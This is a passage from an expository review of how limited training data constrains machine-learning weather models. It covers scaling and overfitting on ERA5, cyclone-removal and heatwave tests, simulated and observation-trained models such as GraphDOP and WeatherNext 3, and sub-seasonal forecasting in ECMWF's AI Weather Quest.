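Subramanian and colleagues then tested whether the trend would continue at larger budgets. The laws gave an optimal size of about 380 million weights for five times the budget and about 1.2 billion for 37.5 times. The team trained networks of 385 million and 1.24 billion weights, which went over the archive about 6 and 14 times respectively. Both ended with a higher loss than the laws predicted. The larger network also did better on its training dates than on held-back dates, and the team considers overfitting to a finite archive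 the most likely cause. Stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting chance details, narrowed this gap but did not bring the loss down to the predicted value.

Chaos or errors in ERA5 could also stop the loss from falling. But they should limit the scores on training dates as well, so they do not explain the gap.

A network can overfit without storing the whole archive. The 1.24 billion weights could hold only about 17 of the 333,000 states, at one value per weight. GraphCast has 37 million weights, fewer than the number of values in a single state, and Subich expects this to make it fairly resistant to overfitting. Pangu-Weather's four networks together have about 256 million weights, and its accuracy was still rising after 100 passes over the hourly data. A small network can therefore train on the same archive for longer than a large one before it overfits, and developers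 who want to benefit from much larger networks will reach the archive's limit first.

The largest runs did worse than predicted when the network was trained again on weather it had already seen many times. Additional passes provide more checks but no new weather, so if progress required only plentiful checks, these runs should have matched the prediction. The shortfall is what the data explanation predicts, though the evidence comes from only two runs of one design.

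Sampling the weather record more often does not make up for its limited length, because successive hours are so alike that this adds far fewer independent examples than states. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) describes a newer NVIDIA model that forecasts in six-hour steps but was trained on hourly states from 1980 onwards to make the dataset as large as possible. Subramanian and colleagues had also used every hour that ERA5 provides.

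A lower training loss also doesn't always mean a better forecast. In *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026) tested the same family of networks, which had trained only on six-hour forecasts, on forecasts of up to ten days for weather from 2018 to 2022. They fitted a separate power law for each of 71 quantities at each lead time. Errors pooled over all quantities could follow a power law well even when the fits for many individual quantities broke down at long lead times, so a developer who tracked only the pooled error would miss the breakdown. The limitation here is in the score, and Kiefer and colleagues suggest weighting the quantities differently and training for longer lead times.

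### Removing strong storms

Besides varying the length of the training record, researchers can remove one kind of weather from it to test whether a network can forecast what it has not seen. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, did this with hurricanes and typhoons. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data may not contain it.

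The team trained one version of FourCastNet on the full ERA5 record for 1979 to 2015 and another on the same record without tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above (sustained winds of at least 96 knots). For other versions, they removed such storms only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific. They then tested all the versions on Category 5 storms (at least 137 knots) from 2018 to 2023.

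The version trained without any strong storms forecast the Category 5 storms to be much too weak. Its training data included plenty of weaker cyclones, but it did not extend what it had learned from them to stronger ones. The versions that lacked strong storms in only one ocean did better, and had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, because they could apply what they had learned from strong storms in other oceans. They could instead have learned that strong storms occur only in certain places, since a network can tell one ocean from another by its inputs.

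The result supports the idea that a model can learn to forecast storms in one ocean from storms in another, but this helps only if a similar storm has happened somewhere.

All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so the usual scores would not have revealed the missing storms. A cyclone core 200 km across covers roughly 0.006% of the Earth's surface. If a forecast is wrong by 40 metres per second throughout that area and has an RMSE of 3 metres per second everywhere else, the global RMSE rises only to about 3.02. A developer could check global RMSE repeatedly without noticing the fault. Scoring the storms separately would reveal it, but the network would still need examples of strong storms to correct it.

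FourCastNet is an early model trained to minimize squared error, which by itself makes forecast storms too weak, and ERA5 also underestimates storm strength. Both problems affected every version of the model, so they cannot explain the difference between versions. But a newer ensemble model might extrapolate better.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three newer models, GenCast, FGN and FourCastNet 3, on 178 tropical cyclones. The operational models improved on the CRPS of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by more near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. The result is encouraging for storms in general, but the evaluation did not include storms stronger than any in the training data.

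The same evaluation provides evidence that early training data have a lasting effect on a model. After the developers fine-tuned the operational models on the starting states of ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts, the models' storms still had a range of strengths close to ERA5's. However, the models had learned the relationship between a storm's wind and its central pressure from the newer data. Hahner and colleagues found that recent fine-tuning data strongly influence the final model. That may well be true for Z500, but fine-tuning did not erase what the models had learned from ERA5 about the strength of cyclones.

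Record-breaking weather can also test models on conditions missing from their training data. In June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest brought temperatures of up to 49.6 °C and broke Canada's national record by 4.6 degrees. Pasche, Wider and colleagues (2024) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet with HRES on this event in *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*. The learned models were trained on data up to 2017, except that Pangu-Weather also used 2019 for tuning, so their data included no such heat in the region.

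In the ordinary summer of 2022, the learned models were generally more accurate than HRES in that region. During the three hottest days of the 2021 heatwave, HRES had smaller errors at lead times up to 6.5 days. At lead times beyond a week, the learned models' errors grew to three or more times their usual size, while HRES's errors roughly doubled. HRES could simulate the heat from physical equations that hold at any temperature, whereas the learned models had to extrapolate beyond their training examples.

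Pasche and colleagues caution against drawing broad conclusions from a few days of weather, and none of the models was best throughout. The learned models also forecast another extreme event, the North American winter storm of February 2021, substantially better than HRES. A rare event need not be difficult for a learned model if the training data contain its ingredients. The cyclone experiment is stronger evidence because it deliberately changed the training data and compared the result with a model trained on the full record.

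### Simulated weather as extra data

Climate models can produce thousands of years of artificial weather, including rare events that the real record lacks. Miloshevich, Cozian and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks*, used such simulations to measure how many years of data a network needs. They simulated 8,000 years with PlaSim, a fairly simple climate model, and trained networks to estimate the probability of an extreme 14-day heatwave over France from maps of Z500, soil moisture and temperature.

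The researchers trained the same kind of network on 100, 800 or 7,200 simulated years and tested it on other simulated years. They used a logarithmic score, which is higher when the network gives a high probability to what then happens, and expressed it as an improvement over always forecasting the usual frequency of heatwaves. With 800 years the score was up to about 10% lower than with 7,200, and with 100 years it was nearly half as high. The network trained on 100 years did not even learn the simple link between dry soil and later heat, which was clear in the longer records.

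The best choice of inputs also depended on the length of the record. With 7,200 years of data, a network did up to 10% better if it received Z500 for the whole Northern Hemisphere instead of only the North Atlantic and Europe. With 100 years, the smaller map gave better forecasts. The distant weather contained useful information, but the network needed many more examples to learn to use it.

Miloshevich and colleagues conclude that a reanalysis of about 70 years gives networks drastically too little data for tasks like heatwave forecasting. GraphCast succeeded with 39 years because it gets far more information from each date. It gets the correct value of every quantity at every place, while a heatwave network gets a single yes or no for each starting date, and the answer is nearly always no. Both tasks have objective checks that take almost no time, and the heatwave study used the same score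 at every length of record, so the difference came from the number of informative examples.

*Long-Range Distillation* (2025) used a weather model trained on reanalysis to generate about 11,000 years of artificial weather, then trained a second network on this data to forecast several weeks ahead with long time steps. Training the second network on 11,000 years instead of 40 cut the CRPS of its four-week forecasts of temperature near the ground by 14%.

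The developers also tested the effect of the samples' variety separately from their number. They trained one network on 40 years' worth of samples drawn at random from the whole simulation, and others on unbroken blocks of simulated years. The network trained on the random 40 years made better forecasts than the one trained on a 100-year block, and only the networks trained on 1,000 and 11,000 years beat it. An unbroken block contains long stretches of similar weather, so a network can learn more from a smaller but more varied set. Real weather comes only in an unbroken block, which is one reason why waiting for more of it improves a model so slowly.

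The gain from the simulation is modest for 275 times as much data, although little of the weather four weeks ahead is predictable. It is surprising that the artificial years helped at all, because the network that produced them had learned from the reanalysis and they contained no new observations of the atmosphere. They did provide many new starting states, each with a possible outcome, which gave the second network a much better estimate of what usually follows a given state. Extra computing can therefore make up for some of the shortage of examples. It cannot correct the first network's errors, and any kind of weather that the first network fails to produce will also be missing from the second network's training.

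The same limit applies to physics-based simulations. Watt-Meyer, Dresdner and colleagues (2023) trained ACE, a learned climate model, on 100 years of output from the atmospheric part of the US weather model. They preferred simulated data partly because reanalysis offers a limited number of samples, all from the recent past. ACE could simulate 100 years without becoming unstable.

To keep the experiment simple, the team had repeated the same yearly cycle of ocean temperatures throughout the hundred years of training simulations. They later ran ACE with the real ocean temperatures for 1990 to 2020, some of them warmer than any in its training data. ACE remained stable, but it was too cold near the ground, especially over land, and it did not reproduce the differences from year to year. As in the cyclone experiment, the amount of training data mattered less than whether it included the test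 conditions.

Watt-Meyer and colleagues point out that simulated data have their own biases, and suggest fine-tuning on reanalysis as a remedy. Rasp and Thuerey had already pre-trained a weather network on climate simulations in 2021. According to Subich, the developers of two later models, ClimaX and Aurora, report improvements from adding sources such as climate simulations to their training data. This approach can combine varied examples from the simulator with accurate ones from the observed record. But Aurora's training data also cover air pollution and the state of the sea, and Subramanian and colleagues note that this mixture makes it harder to interpret how the model improves with scale. Training the same network with and without the simulated years would measure their contribution.

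## Models trained on raw observations instead of a reanalysis

Simulated weather carries over the errors of the model that produced it. ERA5 has a milder version of this problem because a physics-based model fills the gaps between its measurements. Even in 2019, ERA5 used only about 6 million observations for each six-hourly state, while GraphCast learned to predict 236 million values. Most of GraphCast's training targets were therefore estimates for places and quantities that nobody had measured directly. Several groups have since trained networks on the measurements themselves, which tests whether machine-learning forecasting needs carefully prepared targets or only a long record.

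They also hope for better forecasts. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*, point out that ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations, and that many networks trained on it have about the same skill despite different designs. They cite an estimate by the meteorologist George Craig that better forecasting models could add one or two days of lead time, while better starting states could add four or five. A network that trains on analyses and starts its forecasts from them can do little to correct errors in the starting state.

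Such a network can also learn quirks of the system that made the analyses. Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, explains a rainfall fault that ECMWF had to correct in AIFS in 2025. The network had learned an unphysical link between soil moisture and rain, so when an upgrade of the IFS changed the soil moisture in the starting states, AIFS predicted blobs of rain far from any weather system.

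### Inputs and targets

Observations can replace the analysis in a network's input, in its training target, or in both. Aardvark Weather changes mainly the input. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (*Nature*, 2025) presents it as a single network that replaces the whole chain from observations to local forecasts. But Alexe, Boucher and colleagues (2024), in *GraphDOP*, note that Aardvark's developers trained it first on ERA5 and only then on gridded observations. Aardvark forecasts well in the medium range from a limited set of observations, on a coarse grid of about 157 km. It therefore shows that a network can do the work of data assimilation, but not that it can learn to do so without a reanalysis.

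Other developers keep the analysis as a target and add observations as further targets. The largest model of this kind is Google's WeatherNext 3, from September 2026. ECMWF's Direct Observation Prediction project, AI-DOP, goes furthest by using observations as both inputs and targets.

| Model | Starts from | Learns to predict | Remaining use of physics-based analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, AIFS | Analysis | Analysis | Training and every forecast |
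| Aardvark | Observations | ERA5, then gridded observations | Training |
| WeatherNext 3 | Analysis and satellite images | Analysis, satellite images, rainfall estimates, station readings, cyclone records | Training and every forecast |
| GraphDOP (AI-DOP, 2024) | Observations | Observations | Screening out some faulty readings |

### How AI-DOP learns from scattered readings

*Data driven weather forecasts trained and initialised directly from observations* (McNally, Lessig and colleagues, 2024) set out the idea behind AI-DOP, and GraphDOP was the first model to use it to produce skilful medium-range forecasts. GraphDOP was trained on observations from 2004 to 2021, including microwave, infrared and visible radiation measured by satellites, wave heights from radar, and readings from weather stations, balloons and other instruments. It takes in all the readings from one 12-hour window and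 predicts the readings in the next.

Like GraphCast, the network has an encoder, a processor and a decoder, but here they also do jobs that a physics-based system handles separately. The encoder combines the readings into a set of numbers on a grid of about 40,000 points, as data assimilation combines them into an analysis. The processor moves those numbers forward in time. The decoder converts them into the reading that a given instrument would record at a given place and time, as the term Hᵢ does in 4D-Var. Angel Rivera, a former forecaster at Spain's weather service, observes that the network no longer produces an analysis but still has to solve the problem that the analysis solved. Rivera (2026) adds in *Predecir el tiempo directamente desde las observaciones* that the network's internal numbers need not correspond to temperature, wind or humidity, because training selects them only for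 how useful they are in prediction.

The decoder has to learn how each instrument behaves. For example, a satellite instrument pointed at an angle measures through more air than one pointed straight down, which changes the radiation it records. When Boucher and colleagues set the viewing angle to straight down for every reading, the predictions changed, which they took as evidence that the network had learned this effect.

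In simplified form, GraphDOP's training loss is

L = (1/N) Σ wₒ (pₒ − yₒ)²

where the sum runs over the N observations in the target window, pₒ is the predicted reading, yₒ is the actual one, and wₒ is a weight for the type of instrument. A place without a reading adds no term, so the developers do not need to fill in missing values. The weights matter because satellites supply far more readings than balloons do. If a window held a million satellite readings and a thousand balloon readings, with errors of the same size, the balloons would account for only a thousandth of an unweighted loss.

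GraphDOP forecasts the jet stream over an empty stretch of the Pacific in detail, although its training loss has no term for the wind there. Satellites pass over that ocean, and the network is trained to predict the radiation they record. Where balloons and satellites observe the same weather, it can learn how wind relates to radiation and then apply that relationship elsewhere. The developers also hide a quarter of the satellite readings and half of the other readings at random during training, which makes the network less likely to memorise them.

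*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) describes a network explicitly trained to fill gaps. It reconstructs each station's reading from its surroundings, with that reading removed from the input. The developers calculate the loss only at grid cells that contain a station, and because the stations are on land, they restrict the whole model to land.

Raw readings contain instrument errors, but random errors do less harm than one might expect. Suppose the true value is x and a thermometer reads x plus a random error with a typical size of r and an average of zero. The expected squared error of a forecast p is then

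(p − x)² + r²

A thermometer's random error adds the same amount, on average, to every forecast's score, so the true value still scores best. Random error does slow learning, because the network needs more readings to average it out. A consistent error is worse. If the thermometer always reads half a degree too high, a forecast that is half a degree too warm scores best. Data assimilation corrects many such errors before they reach ERA5, but a network trained on raw readings must learn to correct them or its forecasts will have the same errors.

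Training on raw observations still relies a little on physics-based models. GraphDOP's developers compared some conventional observations with ERA5 to remove gross errors. They left out winds inferred from drifting clouds in satellite images, because the heights assigned to these winds usually depend on a physics-based forecast. ECMWF's 2026 version does use these winds.

### Skill against the IFS and AIFS

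Alexe and colleagues compared GraphDOP with the IFS for the winter of 2022–23. One day ahead, GraphDOP's temperature errors at weather stations were 15% smaller. At three to five days, it was better in the tropics and worse in the Northern Hemisphere. GraphDOP had about five hours of later observations. The IFS forecasts were also raw, and statistical correction can reduce their errors at stations by 10 to 15%, about the same as GraphDOP's advantage at one day.

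Higher up, the IFS was clearly better. Globally, it better predicted every channel of the microwave readings that are sensitive to temperature at different heights, although GraphDOP did better in the tropics on a channel that reflects the lower atmosphere. Scored against ERA5, GraphDOP beat climatology on most quantities for up to five days. Its forecast had Hurricane Ian following roughly the right path but moving too slowly. The team concluded that its medium-range skill was "not yet close" to that of the best physics-based systems.

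A year later the gap was smaller. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues) scored a newer GraphDOP and the IFS against observations for June 2022, on the same grids. Above the surface in the Northern Hemisphere, the two were about equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours, and then the IFS's errors grew more slowly. Near the ground, GraphDOP's temperature error started at 1.8 degrees, against 2.4 for the IFS, and stayed lower until day four. Its forecasts of 10-metre wind were better for all ten days.

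The new version had more observations, but it also predicted each 12-hour window in four shorter steps, so the improvement does not come from data alone. Boucher and colleagues found higher errors in winter, which they attribute partly to weather that is harder to predict and partly to missing observations of winter conditions, such as snow.

McNally, Alexe and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *Skillful weather predictions from observations alone* that their model had many deficiencies compared with both the IFS and AIFS, though its results were comparable on some surface scores. AIFS beats the IFS in the medium range, so a model that trails the IFS above the surface after a day and a half probably trails AIFS by more.

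GraphDOP's 12-hour input was probably a handicap. Its developers called it a key limitation, because physics-based forecasting suggests that a good ten-day forecast needs more of the atmosphere's recent history. ECMWF's newer model, a version of AIFS trained on gridded observations, processes the last 30 hours in five six-hour windows before forecasting. Grid cells without an observation are marked as missing. In early tests, this version of AIFS reduced error growth during the rollout, even though it used far fewer observations than GraphDOP.

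### The real-time prototype

ECMWF now runs the newer model every day on live observations. *From observations to forecasts* (2026) lists the model's inputs: microwave and infrared readings from satellites, ocean winds measured by radar, the bending of satellite navigation signals as they pass through the air, and measurements from stations, ships, buoys, balloons and aircraft. One version uses a grid of about 100 km and another a grid of about 30 km. Both produce forecasts within minutes of the latest observations, without waiting for 4D-Var, and ECMWF expects that hourly or half-hourly forecasts would be possible.

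A live model cannot rely on a cleaned record. Observations arrive late or faulty, instruments fail, and new satellites replace old ones. These problems affect AIFS less because data assimilation turns whatever arrives into the same set of quantities. An observation-only model has to handle them itself, and hindcasts with a fixed set of inputs do not test whether it can. ECMWF reports that the prototype can capture significant weather events, but a few successful cases are much weaker evidence than months of scores.

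### WeatherNext 3

Google combined analyses with observations. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *WeatherNext 3* that the newest global analysis available to a forecaster is always 6 to 12 hours old. Their model takes in two analyses and the 12 latest hourly satellite images, the newest about an hour old, and makes a new forecast every hour. Like its predecessor, it is trained to minimize CRPS.

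The developers also trained it to predict several new targets, including two satellite-based estimates of hourly rainfall, since ERA5's rainfall is unreliable. Another target is temperature and humidity readings from roughly 20,000 weather stations, along with ships and buoys. The network can predict these readings for any point on Earth, given the point's location and height. To test this, the team kept a random 5% of the stations, about 1,000, out of training. The model's errors at those stations were substantially lower than those of competing global models.

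Forecasts at the held-out stations show that the model did more than memorise local corrections. But most of the densest station networks are in Europe and North America, so an unseen station often has a neighbour that the model trained on. Early versions had strong biases in the Andes, the Himalayas and some polar seas, where readings are scarce. The team greatly reduced these biases, without harming forecasts at the held-out stations, by choosing 2,000 random locations for every hour and filling them with values from the analysis.

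The station readings probably taught the network little about how weather develops, because the developers trained the part that predicts them last, with the rest of the network frozen. That part converts a forecast learned mainly from analyses into local temperatures, much as statistical post-processing does. WeatherNext 3 is also larger than its predecessor and uses a finer grid, so its gains can't all be attributed to the new targets.

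The rainfall scores again depend on which record is used as the truth. Google's announcement, quoted by 9to5Google, reports CRPS improvements of up to 60% when scored against IMERG, NASA's satellite rainfall estimate, 30% against a radar-based record and 10% against rain gauges. The largest gain was on IMERG, which was one of the model's training targets. The gauges are more independent but, like weather stations, tend to understate a model's lead. The true improvement probably lies between the extremes.

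Training targets taken from different sources can also be inconsistent with each other. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model trained on satellite observations* (2026) describes a network with the same design as AIFS that learns rain from IMERG and nearly everything else from ERA5. Its developers had to drop ERA5's snowfall and surface runoff because they would have been inconsistent with the new rainfall. They also had to start the training record in June 2000, when IMERG begins, losing the two decades before it.

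### A reanalysis without a physics model

In July 2026 ECMWF described an experiment in which its observation-trained version of AIFS reconstructed past weather. The model took one working day to produce the state of the atmosphere at six-hour intervals from 1981 to 2022, on a grid of about 112 km, while ERA5 took years of computing.

ECMWF checked the result against observations that neither the model nor ERA5 had used. Errors in high-level winds were close to ERA5's at the same resolution. Accuracy for some surface quantities was between that of ERA5 and its predecessor, ERA-Interim. The model had also learned the balance between wind and pressure that the Earth's rotation imposes, which a physics-based model gets from its equations. It made very dry air too humid and hurricanes too weak, although a 112 km grid would weaken hurricanes anyway.

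ECMWF intends such datasets to complement ERA5 and its successor, ERA6, which it still expects to supply the training data for leading forecast models. The experiment nevertheless weakens the case that only a physics-based model can produce good training data, because a network trained without reanalysis data recovered most of the large-scale structure of a reanalysis from measurements alone.

### Prepared answers or a long record

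Models trained on observations now compete with physics-based forecasts near the ground and for the first day or so higher up, but they fall behind later. This pattern fits what ERA5 adds to the measurements. Near the ground, stations are plentiful and ERA5 is relatively weak, so a network loses little by learning from the readings directly. Higher up, direct measurements are sparse, and ERA5's physics-based model provides a consistent estimate of the atmosphere that a network would otherwise have to infer from satellite radiation. Some of the advantage near the ground may also come from testing these models on the same kind of station readings they train on.

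The remaining gap overstates the value of training on a reanalysis because GraphDOP had several other handicaps. Its 18 years of training data contain about 13,150 separate 12-hour windows, less than a quarter of the number of states that GraphCast trained on. It used a grid of about 1 degree and only some of the available instruments, and its squared-error loss blurred the later days of the forecast. A fair test would train the same network twice on the same years and grid, once with ERA5 as the target and once with raw observations, and score both versions against observations that neither had used.

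The comparison is weaker evidence about checking. A program can score predicted readings from a past date as quickly as it can score a forecast against ERA5, and both scores are objective. Scores against raw observations are noisier and cover fewer places, so a supporter of the checking explanation could attribute part of the gap to them. But the models also train on these observations, so the comparison can't separate the effect of noisier checking from the effect of poorer data.

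Supporters of the data explanation can accept it whether or not observation-only models catch up with those trained on a reanalysis, since both kinds depend on decades of measurements. Raw readings need no separate labels, because each new reading shows what an earlier forecast should have predicted. Language models learn from unlabelled text in a similar way, by predicting the next word. If observation-only models do catch up, the amount of recorded weather will have mattered more than the work of turning it into a reanalysis.

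ERA6 will allow a different test, in which the reanalysis is improved instead of removed. According to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026), the first part, covering 2007 onwards, should appear towards the end of 2027. Developers could then train the same network on the same years of ERA5 and ERA6 and score both versions the same way. A marked gain would show the value of better-prepared training targets, provided ERA6 does not also draw on many measurements that ERA5 left out.

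## Forecasts three to six weeks ahead

A better reanalysis would improve the training answers for every past date but would not add any dates. The number of dates matters most for forecasts three to six weeks ahead, which are part of the sub-seasonal range. Developers of these forecasts have the same ERA5 archive as the developers of GraphCast and GenCast, and a program can score a week-four hindcast as quickly and objectively as a day-four one. Yet learned models that beat the best physics-based systems at ten days have only matched them at three to six weeks.

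Earlier attempts did worse. In 2021, the World Meteorological Organization challenged teams to improve on climatology and on corrected ECMWF forecasts, and *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that progress was modest. On a later benchmark, ChaosBench, models built for ordinary weather forecasting often did worse than climatology after about ten days.

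### Where skill comes from after two weeks

After about two weeks, chaos has erased most of the information in the starting state. The remaining forecast skill comes from slowly changing parts of the Earth system, which shift the odds of particular kinds of weather. During an El Niño, for example, the surface of the tropical Pacific stays unusually warm for months, which moves tropical rainfall and alters the jet streams. Dry soil can keep a region warmer than usual for weeks.

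The Madden–Julian oscillation (MJO) is a region of heavy cloud and rain, thousands of kilometres across, that moves eastward around the tropics over 30 to 60 days. A forecaster who knows where it is today has some idea where tropical rain will be heavy in three weeks. Tropical storms are also more frequent where the MJO strengthens rain clouds.

In winter, the stratosphere also affects the weather weeks ahead. Strong westerly winds normally circle the Arctic about 30 km up, but in some winters they weaken and reverse within days, which meteorologists call a sudden stratospheric warming. For several weeks afterward, northern Europe tends to be cold and dry, and southern Europe warm and wet.

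These influences are weak, and some are absent for long periods, so meteorologists call this range a "predictability desert". Forecasters estimate the chance that a whole week will be warmer, wetter or stormier than usual, rather than trying to predict the weather on a particular day.

### How few cases the archive holds

The 39 years on which GraphCast trained give 2,028 separate weekly averages to forecast. Fewer of these cases are independent, because the ocean may barely change from one week to the next. Only three very strong El Niños occurred in those years, in 1982–83, 1997–98 and 2015–16. Four sudden stratospheric warmings occurred between 2007 and 2011, and at that rate 39 years would contain about 30.

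For ten-day forecasts, the size of the globe makes up for some of the shortage of examples, because a storm over one ocean helps show how storms develop over another. But there is only one tropical Pacific and one ring of winds around the Arctic, so each El Niño or stratospheric warming is a single example, however many grid points it affects.

Weak influences also need more examples than strong ones. A correlation estimated from n independent cases has a standard error of about 1/√n, so a true correlation of r stands two standard errors above zero only if

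n = 4 / r²

Detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes 16 cases, detecting one of 0.2 takes 100, and detecting one of 0.1 takes 400. Thirty stratospheric warmings are therefore enough to detect a correlation of about 0.37 with the weather that follows, but not one of 0.2.

Testing needs the same scarce cases as training, and no year can be used for both. One held-back year supplies many nearly independent ten-day forecasts, but it may contain no stratospheric warming. When ECMWF built its first learned model for the sub-seasonal range, it kept 2007 to 2011 out of training, which left 41 of the 46 years from 1979 to 2024 (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*). Researchers who test physics-based models at this range typically use about 20 years, which would have taken almost half of the record.

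### Scoring the odds of a week's weather

ECMWF scores these forecasts with the ranked probability skill score (RPSS). According to ECMWF's *Evaluation System*, the scorers take 20 years of past weeks for each place and time of year and divide them into five equally likely categories, such as the coldest fifth, the next coldest and so on. A forecast gives a probability for each category. Its penalty is

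RPS = Σ (Yₖ − Oₖ)²

where Yₖ is the forecast probability that the week falls in category k or a lower one, and Oₖ is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. The skill score compares this penalty with that of climatology, which gives every category a 20% chance:

RPSS = 1 − RPS of the forecast / RPS of climatology

As with other skill scores, a score of 1 is perfect and a score below 0 is worse than the reference. To score a whole season, ECMWF adds up the area-weighted penalties over all weeks and places before dividing. The table shows three temperature forecasts for one place and week.

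| Probabilities, coldest to warmest fifth | RPSS if the week is in the warmest fifth | RPSS if it is in the coldest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% (climatology) | 0 | 0 |
| 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% | 0.36 | −0.47 |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% | 1 | −2.33 |

If the probabilities in the second row are exactly right, the warmest fifth is three times as likely as the coldest. Over many such weeks, that forecast's average penalty is 0.735, against 0.80 for climatology, so its RPSS is 0.08. The confident forecast in the third row would have an RPSS of about −0.88 over the same weeks. A forecaster who knows the odds perfectly can therefore score only about 0.1 when those odds differ moderately from climatology.

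### The AI Weather Quest

In August 2025 ECMWF began the AI Weather Quest, a competition in which teams submit real-time forecasts every week. Each forecast covers days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32, which the organisers call weeks three and four. Teams predict the probability that temperature and rainfall over land, and air pressure everywhere, will fall into each of five categories. ECMWF scores the entries against an early release of ERA5 and, over each 13-week season, ranks the teams that used the same model every week. More than 45 teams took part in the first year, according to ECMWF (2026).

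MicroEnsemble, a team led by Microsoft, won the September to November 2025 season with a system called MicroDuet. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* that MicroDuet came first for all three quantities at both lead times. It beat the physics-based forecasts of six weather agencies, a combination of all six, and the entries of 34 teams. Its rainfall scores were only 0.06 to 0.07, but each of the six agencies' forecasts scored below zero for rain. Two of the paper's co-authors work at ECMWF, which runs the competition, but this is unlikely to have affected the ranking because the scoring code is public.

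MicroDuet corrects ECMWF's physics-based ensemble rather than simulating the atmosphere itself. It averages two versions of the forecast, one made directly from the ensemble and the other from a copy that a neural network has already adjusted. Each version converts the ensemble into category odds, shifts the odds at each place and time of year to remove errors that past forecasts made repeatedly, and blends them with recent observations and climatology. The developers retrain the last two steps every day, using only data that would have been available at the time.

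A much simpler correction came close to MicroEnsemble in the December to February season. Lu Peng of the Jiangsu Climate Center in China finished second at three weeks and third at four, behind MicroEnsemble both times. Lu blended two sets of probabilities from the IFS. One set compares the forecast with the IFS's own past forecasts, so a model that always runs warm does not predict warmth by default. The other compares it with past weather in ERA5, after subtracting the forecast's average error over the last few weeks for temperature and pressure. The rainfall method took fewer than 100 extra lines of code and runs in under ten seconds on an ordinary computer, according to ECMWF (2026). ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026) gives Lu's scores beside those of the IFS.

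| RPSS, December 2025 to February 2026 | Lu, week 3 | IFS, week 3 | Lu, week 4 | IFS, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Air pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Rainfall | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |

Seven of the 18 teams eligible for the ranking that winter beat climatology. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) compared the best entry of each type with the IFS over the first two seasons. MicroDuet was significantly better than the IFS for every quantity and lead time, but the best fully learned model was significantly better only for rainfall.

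### AIFS-SUBS and FuXi-S2S

ECMWF's team entered several fully learned models, which do not rely on a physics-based forecast. AIFS-SUBS adapts AIFS ENS, ECMWF's operational learned ensemble. Schloer and colleagues lengthened its time step from 6 to 24 hours, so a six-week forecast takes 42 steps instead of 168 and errors have fewer chances to build up. They also added more stratospheric levels and the heat radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere, which reveals the MJO's clouds.

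In hindcasts for 2007 to 2011, AIFS-SUBS was about as skilful as the IFS from week two to week six, although its tropical near-surface temperature forecasts were worse in weeks five and six. It predicted the cloud part of the MJO with useful skill for 33 days, compared with 25 for the IFS. In forecasts started on 13 January 2009, half of its members predicted the sudden stratospheric warming later that month, while no IFS members did. Schloer and colleagues warn that five years contain few independent MJO episodes and that four stratospheric warmings are too few for firm conclusions.

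They entered the Quest with a version trained only on ERA5. Over 29 weeks from mid-August 2025, its average score for the three quantities was slightly higher than the IFS's and the highest among the fully learned models they compared. The IFS was better for temperature, the two were level for pressure, and the learned model was significantly better for rainfall at week three. ECMWF has since started running AIFS-SUBS in real time as an experiment. Each forecast uses about 1/200 of the energy of an IFS forecast, partly because the learned model has a coarser grid and far fewer vertical levels.

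FuXi-S2S, from Fudan University and Chinese partners, trains on daily averages from ERA5. It creates an ensemble by adding learned random changes to the network's internal numbers. In its developers' tests, it predicted the MJO skilfully for 36 days, against 30 for ECMWF's physics-based system. In the Quest, however, it had a significantly lower average score than ECMWF's learned model. Guan and colleagues also found that corrected IFS forecasts for 2017 to 2021 were better than FuXi-S2S's at 96 to 100% of grid points, depending on the quantity and lead time.

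Beucler and colleagues (October 2026) instead rank FuXi-S2S highest among largely data-driven systems. They may be counting later seasons or different entries, since the same team also submits an average of three learned models and a blend with ECMWF's forecasts. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* list the team among the top scorers for March to May 2026, along with SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42. A model from the energy company Envision led the next ranking, ahead of nearly 20 teams, according to the Chinese financial site 中金在线 (2026) in *“远景天机”登顶欧洲权威气象大赛榜首*.

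### A shortage of independent cases

The data explanation fits the order of these results. The methods that did best need to learn little from the archive, because the IFS supplies the physics. A correction such as Lu's needs only the typical error at each place, and a few weeks or years of past forecasts are enough to estimate it. A fully learned model has to learn everything from ERA5, including the effects of events that occurred only a few times in 40 years.

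The four-week temperature forecasts that improved with thousands of simulated training years support the same conclusion. Schloer and colleagues suggest adding the physics-based system's past forecasts to their model's training data so that it can learn which patterns are predictable.

AIFS-SUBS complicates this account, because it never trains on week-four outcomes. Its developers trained it first on one-day forecasts, for which the archive has plenty of examples, and then on three-day rollouts. Training on longer rollouts did not improve its scores. Like a physics-based model, it depends on many short steps producing the right slow behaviour. Its weaknesses may therefore come less from the small number of El Niños in the archive than from missing parts of the Earth system. AIFS-SUBS forecasts only the atmosphere, not the ocean surface, sea ice and soil, which provide much of the skill at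 this range. Schloer and colleagues plan to add them.

### The limit of predictability

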